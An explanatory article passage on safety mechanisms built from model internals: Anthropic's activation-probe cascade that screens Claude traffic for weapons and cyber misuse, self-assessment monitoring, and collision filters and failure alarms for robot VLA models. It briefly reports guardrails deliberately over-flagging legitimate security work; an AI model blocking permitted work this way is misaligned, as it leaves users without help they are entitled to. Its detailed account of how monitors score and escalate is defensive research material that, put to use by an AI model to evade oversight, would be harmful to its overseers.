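Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange. The function $\ell$ is the standard cross-entropy penalty, which is close to zero for a confident correct score and large for a confident wrong one. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers used $\tau = 1$.

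Take an exchange with only three positions, whose smoothed scores are −4, −4 and +3. The weights come to about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| True label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, a streaming guardrail should produce scores like these, low during the harmless opening and high once the harm begins. Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for the two low scores, while softmax weights almost remove that penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and softmax weights triple the penalty for it.

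The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The probe worked best when it read every layer, letting through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5 itself. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it suited the first stage of a cascade better than the final decision.

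### The production system, step by step

The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model writes, a linear probe on its activations updates a score for the exchange. If the score stays below the threshold, nothing further happens and the check has cost almost nothing. If the score crosses it, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and then combines the two raw scores:

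$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above 0. An exchange with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 gets 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and passes. With a probe score of 6 and the same classifier score, it gets 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, and the system refuses. The probe score still affects the decision after escalation, and a very high one can outweigh the classifier's score. Combining the scores works better than using the classifier alone because the probe and classifier make partly different mistakes.

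Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, so about 94.5% needed only the probe. The system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs. The "exchange classifier" in the second row replaced separate checks of the prompt and answer with one model that reads both together.

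| System | How it checks | Computation relative to the first system | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for prompts, another for answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe on everything, probe and classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

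The 3.5% is a share of the computation the last-generation guardrail needs, not of the computation needed to run Claude. If the last-generation version in the table added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as Anthropic's original system did, the production system would add about 0.8%.

The gain in refusal rates is smaller. The researchers stress that refusals fell from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The two systems in between refused less than the production system does. Most of the reduction in refusals therefore came before the probe was added. The probe's contribution was to reduce computation. The figures also come from different periods, so some of the differences may reflect changes in what users asked.

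### How the escalation rate sets the cost

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of the traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Set the second stage's compute, $c_2$, to 1. In the older cascade, the first stage was a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute was 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is practically zero and the escalated fraction, $f$, is 0.055, so average compute is 0.055. That is about one eighth of 0.433, which matches the reported eightfold saving.

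| Share of traffic escalated | First stage is a small classifier | First stage is a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.343 | 0.01 |
| 5.5% | 0.388 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.50 |

Computation cannot fall below 0.333 when a small classifier screens traffic first, however rarely it escalates. If a probe does the screening instead, computation is proportional to the escalation rate. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, that rate is almost the same as the probe's false positive rate at the escalation threshold.

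This is why the savings in the paper vary so much. In an offline test, a probe and the Haiku-based classifier together caught more attacks than the classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which implies that about 1% of exchanges reached the second stage. In the real deployment, 5.5% did, so the saving over running the same classifier on everything is about 18-fold. Classifiers that process text also came to need less computation. The production system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, but the older cascade, with its newer models and more efficient software, accounts for a factor of 5.4. The probe and the lower escalation rate account for the remaining factor of eight.

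A service whose users mostly work in biology or computer security would probably have a higher escalation rate than a general chatbot, so its saving would be smaller.

Reuse also saves time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a probe's score is available as soon as the model has processed a token, whereas a separate classifier that checks answers must first run at least one pass of its own. A cascade adds this delay only to the cases it escalates.

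### Probes in commercial use

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published very similar designs in the same month. Google's paper, by Kramár and colleagues, concerns cyberattacks, and Anthropic soon extended its own probes to that field. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse of Claude in real time and expected some friction for legitimate security researchers.

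Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, have since described the same arrangement for several releases. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model that judges what the probe escalates. Both contribute to the verdict. The July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the same design. It also mentions using probes to find samples of real traffic about software vulnerabilities for testing the safeguards.

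By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the escalated traffic as anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, but it also sends legitimate security work to the second stage, which raises $f$. When the system blocks a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so after a false alarm the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

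These false alarms are partly deliberate. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that it set a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but still more than Opus 5. A first stage that uses little compute makes it practical to check everything, but where to draw the line between attackers and defenders is a separate decision.

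OpenAI has also used a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 first use a fast classifier to determine whether a text concerns biology, then run a check that needs more computation only if it does. This saves computation by running the second check on only some texts, which doesn't require access to the model's activations.

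### Reusing the whole conversation

Anthropic has also found a way to reuse computation without a probe. As a language model writes, it caches the attention keys and related vectors of all earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new word. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this cache to have Claude judge its own conversations. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and the model briefly assesses whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

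If a conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the instruction and assessment together take 100, the model processes 1% as many tokens as it would by rereading the conversation. This takes roughly as much computation as running a classifier one hundredth of the model's size over the whole text. For a 200-token conversation, the same 100 tokens would be 50% of the conversation's length. The method therefore adds the least computation, relative to the conversation's length, on the long conversations that require the most computation from an external classifier.

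On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the production system refuses (0.05%), and the assessment is available only after the response. Zhang and colleagues use it to add a layer of monitoring and to improve other classifiers. Since June 2026, when it was introduced, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

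## How is a robot's own attention used to avoid collisions?

A guardrail for a robot arm that receives 20 commands a second has only 50 milliseconds to check each one, whereas a chatbot's guardrail can hold back an answer while a slower classifier checks it. In those 50 milliseconds, a collision filter has to locate the objects on the table and separate the one the robot should touch from those it should avoid. If the instruction is "put the mug on the plate", a filter that keeps the gripper away from every object will stop it from picking up the mug. If the filter makes an exception for the wrong object, the arm may hit that object.

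Which object the robot should be allowed to approach depends on the instruction and on how far the task has progressed. Once the gripper holds the mug, the plate becomes the object to approach. A separate vision-language model can work this out from an image, but it is too slow to run at every step. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) found that naming an obstacle took about 1,146 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and a detector took another 458 to find it in two camera views. Together, that is as long as 32 control steps.

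### Naming the obstacle once

AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues published in December 2025, has the vision-language model name an obstacle once, at the start of a task. After the detector finds the obstacle, the software combines depth points from two cameras, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. From then on, the filter only has to keep the two ellipsoids apart, which takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the time the guarded model needs.

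To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The obstacle stands near the target at Level I and in the arm's path at Level II. With $\pi_{0.5}$ as the guarded model, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the object it has to pick up.

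Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model identifies the right object and the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, mostly because these conditions weren't met. The model identified the wrong object, the detector got the object's position wrong, or the software discarded too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. In other cases, the robot hit something with a part of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

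Naming an obstacle only once also makes a mistake permanent. Agarwal's filter uses the same naming step, and in 6 of 624 episodes the vision-language model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter protected the wrong object. If a person pushes the obstacle aside, AEGIS keeps the gripper away from an empty spot, even if the obstacle was named correctly.

### Choosing one attention head

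KNOWS, the filter that Park and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a single attention head to identify the target and treats every other object in the scene as an obstacle.

Averaging attention over all heads would give a blurred picture. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ spreads its attention broadly over the gripper, the arm and the objects, with the emphasis shifting between phases of a task. Park and colleagues therefore looked for individual heads that single out the target. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on four episodes, one from each task in SafeLIBERO's Spatial suite, and recorded how much weight each head gave to each image patch while the model computed its movements. A filter using exact object positions from the simulator prevented collisions during these runs, so that accidents would not distort the measurements.

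For each head, the researchers averaged the attention on the object that mattered at the time, which was the target while the arm reached for it and the destination while the arm placed it. Only a few heads scored high. The best was head 3 in layer 12, and KNOWS uses it for every task in the main experiments. (Its attention early in an episode also correlates with whether the robot will complete the task.)

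The researchers selected the attention head using only four episodes, which came from the same benchmark they then used to test the filter. The head also worked on three suites that were not used to select it, but these use the same simulator and robot as the first. Park and colleagues expect the method to transfer to other transformer-based robot models, and suspect that weaker ones would have more diffuse attention.

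KNOWS avoids the slowdown that reading attention weights can cause. It keeps the fast attention implementation and saves only the inputs to the attention layers. After the model has produced its commands, the software recomputes only the chosen head's weights between the movement positions and the image patches. With eight positions and 256 patches, that is about 2,000 weights.

### Attention per unit of area

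The software next has to convert attention on patches into attention on objects. Let $A_t(p)$ be the head's attention to patch $p$ in frame $t$, and let $c_{i,t}(p)$ be the share of that patch that object $i$ covers. The object's attention mass is

$$m_{i,t} = \sum_p A_t(p)\, c_{i,t}(p)$$

A large object collects more mass simply because it covers more patches. KNOWS therefore divides by the object's visible area in the image, $\alpha_{i,t}$, after adding up both quantities over the last $K$ frames:

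$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}$$

The object with the highest density $d_i$ becomes the target, but only if it leads the runner-up by at least a threshold $\delta$.

Suppose the robot is reaching for a mug that covers 4 patches, next to a cereal box that covers 20, and the software adds up three frames:

| | Mug | Cereal box |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass, frame 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
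| Attention mass, frame 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Attention mass, frame 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Total mass | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total area, in patches | 12 | 60 |
| Density | 0.050 | 0.015 |

The mug has less mass than the box but more than three times its density. Using several frames also matters here, because in frame 2 alone the box has a density of 0.40 / 20 = 0.02 and the mug 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, so a filter that used only that frame would have picked the box.

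The mug's lead of 0.035 exceeds $\delta = 0.02$, so the filter lets the gripper approach it. If the mug's total mass were 0.36, its density would be 0.03 and its lead only 0.015. KNOWS would then select no target and treat the whole scene as obstacles, including the mug. The arm could not pick anything up until the lead grew, so uncertainty delays the task and may prevent it, but doesn't remove protection from any object.

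It is more dangerous when the wrong object receives much more attention than the others, because the filter then stops protecting that object. The arm can also go somewhere other than the target shown in the attention map. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when an object is moved, attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ follows it to the new place, but the arm usually returns to the old one.

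### How the filter limits a movement

Once KNOWS has separated the target from the obstacles, it keeps the gripper away from the obstacles with a control barrier function, a standard tool of control engineering that AEGIS also uses. Engineers define a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, which states that a system stays safe if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. A control barrier function also restricts movement before the robot reaches the boundary, by letting $h$ shrink only slowly when it is already small.

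The usual form of this condition applies to continuous motion. Since the robot receives its commands in steps, KNOWS uses the version that Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed and applied to a walking robot:

$$h(t+1) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

In KNOWS, every object has its own ellipsoid, and $h$ measures the gap between that ellipsoid and the gripper's. Let $c_R$ and $c_O$ be the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, and $n$ a direction of length 1 that points from the obstacle towards the gripper. If $r_R$ and $r_O$ are the distances that the two ellipsoids extend from their centres along $n$, then

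$$h = n \cdot (c_R - c_O) - r_R - r_O$$

If the centres are 20 centimetres apart along $n$, the gripper's ellipsoid extends 10 centimetres, and the obstacle's extends 6, then the margin is 4 centimetres. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the margin after the next step must be at least 0.75 × 4 = 3 centimetres, so it can shrink by at most 1 centimetre. If every step shrinks the margin by the maximum allowed, the second step removes 0.75 centimetres, the third removes about 0.56, and about 0.23 centimetres remain after ten steps. In this idealised case, the gripper slows down as it approaches the obstacle and never reaches it.

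The condition also helps the gripper recover from errors. If noise has pushed the margin to −1 centimetre, the margin must rise to at least −0.75 centimetres at the next step, so the gripper backs away. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery important in practice because sensors and models of the robot are never exact.

A small optimisation then changes the model's command as little as possible while satisfying the condition for every obstacle. If the command is to move 2 centimetres towards the obstacle and 1 centimetre sideways, the filter can reduce the 2 centimetres to 1 and keep the sideways movement. It may also rotate the gripper slightly, but it does not change the command to open or close the gripper.

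Agrawal and Sreenath point out that the exact optimisation is generally harder in discrete time than in continuous time. KNOWS replaces $h$ with a straight-line approximation around the current position, which makes the problem quick to solve.

Park and colleagues call $h$ a "practical safety margin" rather than a formal certificate that no collision will occur, because they merged two conditions, one for each side of a plane between the ellipsoids, into a single weaker one. Their filter also controls only the gripper's position and angle. A separate controller moves the joints, and they measured its errors only through the resulting collisions. The condition also has no term for an obstacle's own motion. If the obstacle comes 1 centimetre closer during the step in the example, the margin falls from 4 centimetres to 2 instead of 3, and the filter can respond only at the next step.

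### Results with static and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO and added a third level, in which an obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They made the obstacle slower than the arm but fast enough that a filter has to update the obstacle's position at every step.

They compared KNOWS with the unfiltered model and with a fixed filter that imitates AEGIS. The simulator gives the fixed filter the true obstacle and its position at the start, so the filter cannot make the naming mistakes that a real vision-language model makes, but it never updates this information. In the table, each level's figures are averages over four task suites, and "safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

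| | No filter | Fixed filter | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, static obstacle near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Collisions, static obstacle in the path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| Collisions, moving obstacle | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Safe success, static obstacles | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Safe success, moving obstacle | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was barely better than no filter, while KNOWS worked about as well as it did with static ones. With static obstacles, the fixed filter had fewer collisions than KNOWS in seven of the eight combinations of suite and level. The difference was usually a few percentage points, but on the longest tasks with an obstacle in the path, KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes and the fixed filter in 14%. These tasks have several subtasks, so the target changes along the way, which probably gives the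 attention signal more chances to be wrong.

Tracking accounts for part of the large gain with moving obstacles. Unlike the fixed filter, KNOWS identifies the target from attention and tracks every object. Agarwal's filter partly separates the two effects because it tracks without reading attention. It names the obstacle once, then follows it from frame to frame by tracking points in the camera image. In one test, an obstacle moved 30 centimetres away and stopped. The robot collided in 30% of episodes when the filter kept the obstacle's starting position, and in 23% to 25% when it tracked the obstacle regularly, so tracking by itself prevents some collisions. Attention removes the need to name an obstacle and lets the exception for the target move from the mug to the plate during the task.

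The advantage over a fixed filter also depends on how the obstacle moves. Agarwal reran the AEGIS code with obstacles moving at 5 centimetres a second, some in a circle with a radius of 2.5 centimetres. Across the five kinds of motion, AEGIS reduced the collision rate from 62% to 38%, a much larger reduction than the fixed filter achieved in Park and colleagues' test. Agarwal's own filter reduced it to 28%, though it also covers more of the arm.

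### Where the 49 milliseconds go

Park and colleagues measured how long each part of KNOWS takes:

| Component | Milliseconds | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Computing eight commands | 243 | Guarded model |
| Reading the attention head | 0.8 | Guarded model |
| Finding the objects in the image | 19.3 | Separate segmentation model |
| Computing the objects' positions | 9.1 | Depth camera |
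| Identifying the target | 9.4 | Attention combined with object outlines |
| Finding the closest safe movement | 11.4 | Optimisation software |
| Whole filter, per control step | 49.3 | |

Reading attention takes almost no time and happens only once every eight commands. But attention only indicates which object is the target. To find the obstacles' positions and shapes, KNOWS needs a depth camera and a separate segmentation model, which the researchers fine-tuned to outline movable objects. Reading attention replaces the vision-language model, which would take more than a second, but not the rest of the perception system.

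To save time, KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to each object only once and then moves just its centre, which may also be safer than refitting. When Agarwal repeatedly refitted the ellipsoid of a stationary obstacle, collisions rose by 8.8 percentage points because the estimated shape changed from frame to frame. KNOWS also keeps an object's estimated position fixed while the arm hides it, and compares colours to avoid mixing up two objects.

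The filter takes 49.3 milliseconds in total, which barely fits into a 50-millisecond control step. The guarded model takes another 243 milliseconds for every eight commands, or about 30 per step. The researchers ran the model and the filter on separate workstation graphics processors. If a robot had to run them one after the other, each step would take about 80 milliseconds, and the arm could receive only 12 or 13 commands a second. Park and colleagues suggest using a lighter segmentation model or lower image resolution to save time. Agarwal's point tracking takes 3.1 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor and runs at every fifth step, but it follows only one obstacle.

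### Protecting the rest of the arm

KNOWS protects only the gripper, so even with perfect attention and tracking, the elbow or upper arm can still knock a glass off the table. Park and colleagues observed such collisions. Errors in the depth data cause other collisions, when an ellipsoid is too small or the tracker confuses objects.

Agarwal covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. With the rest of the filter unchanged, this lowered collisions with static obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%. The optimisation with all five takes only about 2 milliseconds. In tests on a physical arm, where a person moved the obstacle by hand, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

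*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) goes further by protecting the whole arm and any object it holds, since a held box can hit a bottle that the gripper itself clears. Its filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and checks hundreds of points on the arm's surface against it, taking the obstacles' motion into account. On SafeLIBERO, 91.2% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS, which received the true obstacle in this test. When the researchers left the held object out of the checks, the figure fell to 76.7%, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from protecting what the gripper carries.

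The extra protection made some tasks harder. The robot completed 55.5% of tasks with the whole-arm filter and 68.1% with AEGIS, but safe success rates were similar, at 52.1% and 54.4%. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The arm completed two pick-and-place tasks, and the safety margin stayed positive throughout. The results for KNOWS come only from simulation.

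A filter that protects the whole arm still needs an exception for the target. Wilkinson and colleagues take the target and destination from the task description, find them with a detector and remove them from the obstacle map. An attention head could supply the same information at each stage of a task. But the guarded model commands only the gripper's movement, so protecting the whole arm would take more than extra ellipsoids. The filter would also have to predict how the separate controller moves the joints, or control the joints itself.

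### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

A filter can prevent a collision but still cause the robot to fail its task. In Agarwal's tests with static obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but didn't complete the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 21.9% when the filter covered the wrist and forearm. Hu and colleagues had already noticed that this can happen when AEGIS pushes the arm to a position that is rare in the guarded model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. From there the model may behave erratically and never return to the task.

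*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect on a real arm with a filter like that of AEGIS. The robot had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The researchers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and another robot model, GR00T N1.5, on 200 human demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, people took the direct route. In two other sets, 150 of the demonstrations followed varied paths, without obstacles in one set and around obstacles in the other. The table gives the share of 20 episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

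| Training and filter | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths without obstacles, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Varied paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot collided in every episode without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter on, $\pi_{0.5}$ with ordinary training succeeded in only 1 of 20 attempts at each task, compared with 30% and 45% of attempts without it. Training on varied demonstrations restored most of the lost ability, because the model had practised the task from positions like those the filter pushed it into. Every set had the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from their variety.

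Models with varied training still needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the sponge task, the two versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ with varied training avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of episodes. With obstacles unlike those in training, these rates fell to 50% and 35%, compared with 100% when the filter was active.

The filter in these experiments doesn't depend on the guarded model's attention. In KNOWS, the filter uses the model's attention map to find the target, so a correction that pushes the arm into an unfamiliar position could disturb both that map and the model's next movement.

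## Can a robot's internal signals warn that it is about to fail?

An alarm signals that something is going wrong, so the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help. Unlike a collision filter, it doesn't change the robot's next command, and it needs only a score and a threshold, not a map of the obstacles.

Most alarms built from a VLA's internals predict whether the robot will complete its task. Whether it will damage something or hurt someone is a different question, and the tests that Park and colleagues ran on SafeLIBERO illustrate how far the answers can diverge. In one suite with an obstacle near the target, $\pi_{0.5}$ without a filter completed the task in 67.5% of episodes and collided in 86.5%. It did both in 54%:

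| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 54% | 13.5% |
| Task not completed | 32.5% | 0% |

A perfect alarm for task failure would go off in 32.5% of these episodes. It would miss 62% of the episodes with a collision, because in 54% of all episodes the robot hit something and still completed the task. The benchmark places obstacles where the arm is likely to hit them, so the overlap between collisions and task failures will be different in an ordinary kitchen.

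A robot can also act safely and still fail at its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to pick up a houseplant standing beside a book. The attempt with the lowest safety cost, 3, ended with an empty gripper, while the attempt that picked up the plant had a safety cost of 12.

### A running failure score

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector on successful and failed episodes from several tasks. They had noticed that in some robot models, the activations of failing episodes move into the same region whatever the task, so a detector might also recognise failure on tasks it was not trained on.

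Each time the guarded model plans its next movements, SAFE takes the activations of the last layer and combines them into one vector $e_t$. A small two-layer network $g$ and a sigmoid convert this vector to a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training pushes the score up throughout failed episodes and down throughout successful ones. Each label covers a whole episode, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. But the labels record only whether the robot succeeded at the task, so an episode in which it knocks over a glass and then completes the task counts as a success.

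Because the total can only grow, a fixed threshold would eventually flag any long episode. SAFE's threshold therefore changes over time. The researchers take successful episodes that they held back from training, compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and add a margin $h_t$:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the margin wide enough for a chosen share of new successful episodes, such as 85%, to stay below the threshold from start to finish.

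Suppose successful episodes average a score of 4 after 20 plans and 5 after 25, and the margin is 3. In a new episode, the network outputs 0.2 per plan, so after 20 plans the score is 4, below the threshold of 4 + 3 = 7. Then the gripper drops a pot, and the output rises to 0.9 per plan. Five plans later, the score is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, which exceeds the threshold of 5 + 3 = 8, and the alarm goes off.

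Conformal prediction limits only false alarms, and only if new episodes resemble those used to set the margin. On unseen tasks, SAFE exceeded the chosen false positive rate in three of five model-benchmark combinations. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to handle differences between calibration and deployment.

In simulation, SAFE worked almost as well on unseen tasks (average AUROC 0.78) as on familiar ones (0.81). On a real arm, the AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. The best alternative reached 0.60. The 13 real tasks ranged from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, and Gu and colleagues suspect that failures at such varied tasks have too little in common. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) later tested SAFE on $\pi_{0.5}$ and reported higher AUROCs, 0.93 on all six tasks and 0.90 on unseen ones, but again in simulation.

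Simulations can make a detector look better than it is. LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but runs failed episodes to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would tell successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing all episodes of a task at the same step.

SAFE often flagged a failure before a human reviewer would have intervened. For one model in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. At that point the model has processed only the instruction and the opening scene, so the score probably reflects how difficult the situation is for the model rather than a mistake in progress. Such a warning leaves time to call a person, but it doesn't show what will go wrong.

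### Alarms that need no examples of failure

Collecting failures on a real robot is expensive and can be dangerous. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid it by measuring how far the model's current activations lie from those it produces on its fine-tuning data, the demonstrations that prepared it for the task. They use the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

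Here $x$ is the current activation vector, $\mu$ is the average over the fine-tuning data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries rise and fall together. The distance is large when $x$ differs from the average in a direction where the data hardly vary.

Take vectors of two numbers, with an average of $(0, 0)$, a variance of 1 for each number and a covariance of 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

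$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2}{0.36}$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But $(2, -2)$ gets 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, compared with 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4 for $(2, 2)$, because only $(2, 2)$ fits the pattern.

VLA-FAIL computes this distance separately for each movement in the plan and keeps the largest value. Models such as $\pi_{0.5}$ start every plan from random noise, which would make the activations vary even in an unchanged scene. The detector therefore takes the activations from a pass that always starts from the same noise.

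VLA-FAIL also checks whether successive plans agree. A robot typically carries out only the first part of a plan before the model makes a new one, so the rest of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. The detector averages the differences between the two plans' gripper positions over this overlap and divides by the range of the planned movement, because a small disagreement matters more during slow, precise work.

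For example, the old plan might put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps. If the new plan puts it at 10.5, 12.5 and 14.5, the average difference is 0.5, and dividing by the range of 4 gives a score of 0.125. If the new plan puts it at 10, 8 and 6, the average difference is 4 and the score is 1. A good robot sometimes changes its plan too, so the detector smooths the score over time and responds only to persistent disagreement. This second signal comes from the model's output, including movements the robot never carries out, rather than from its activations.

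The alarm goes off if either signal crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a smaller model, X-VLA. They did not test SAFE, which needs failed episodes for training, so the two detectors cannot be ranked. VLA-FAIL was about as accurate as methods that generate 32 plans at every step, and often better, while adding only 1.3% to 2.2% to the time the model needs.

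The researchers compared the two signals using the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Averaged over the six tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, comparing plans scored 0.83, the Mahalanobis distance 0.72 and the combination 0.77, so adding the internal signal lowered average accuracy for this model. With X-VLA, all three scored between 0.91 and 0.95. The main benefit of the internal signal is speed, since it needs no smoothing. In simulation with X-VLA, the combination scored 0.18 on a measure that penalises late and incorrect alarms (lower is better), compared with 0.27 for plans alone. There was no such gain with $\pi_{0.5}$.

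With thresholds set on 20 successful episodes, VLA-FAIL caught 33% to 100% of failures, depending on the model and task, and flagged 0% to 33% of successes.

A jerking arm can hit things, so erratic movement is more closely tied to physical danger than most signs of task failure are. But VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing, such as by ignoring its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety, especially around people.

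Bhardwaj and colleagues also train only on successes, but their linear probe estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If successful episodes take 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates 0.8 at that point, the robot is behind by 0.3, and a large enough lag triggers the alarm. The AUROC was 0.78 on six real tasks. The method measures delay, so it doesn't trigger an alarm when a robot breaks something without falling behind.

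### Attention to the right object

The attention head that KNOWS uses to find the target also carries information about whether an episode succeeds. Park and colleagues recorded the head in 80 simulated episodes of long tasks, of which 44 succeeded and 36 failed. During these episodes, a fixed filter that did not use attention prevented some collisions. For each episode, they computed the head's attention density on the object that mattered at each point in the task.

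| Measurement | AUROC for task success |
|---|---|
| Density on the relevant object, whole episode | 0.70 |
| Density on the target, early in the episode | 0.89 |
| Density on the destination, early in the episode | 0.55 |

"Early" means until the robot picks up the first object or a third of the episode has passed, whichever comes first. The destination doesn't matter yet then, and attention to it predicts almost nothing, which rules out the explanation that successful episodes simply have more concentrated attention on any object. With only 80 episodes, the margin of error on the 0.89 is about ±0.07. Park and colleagues measured a correlation but did not set a threshold or test an alarm on new episodes.

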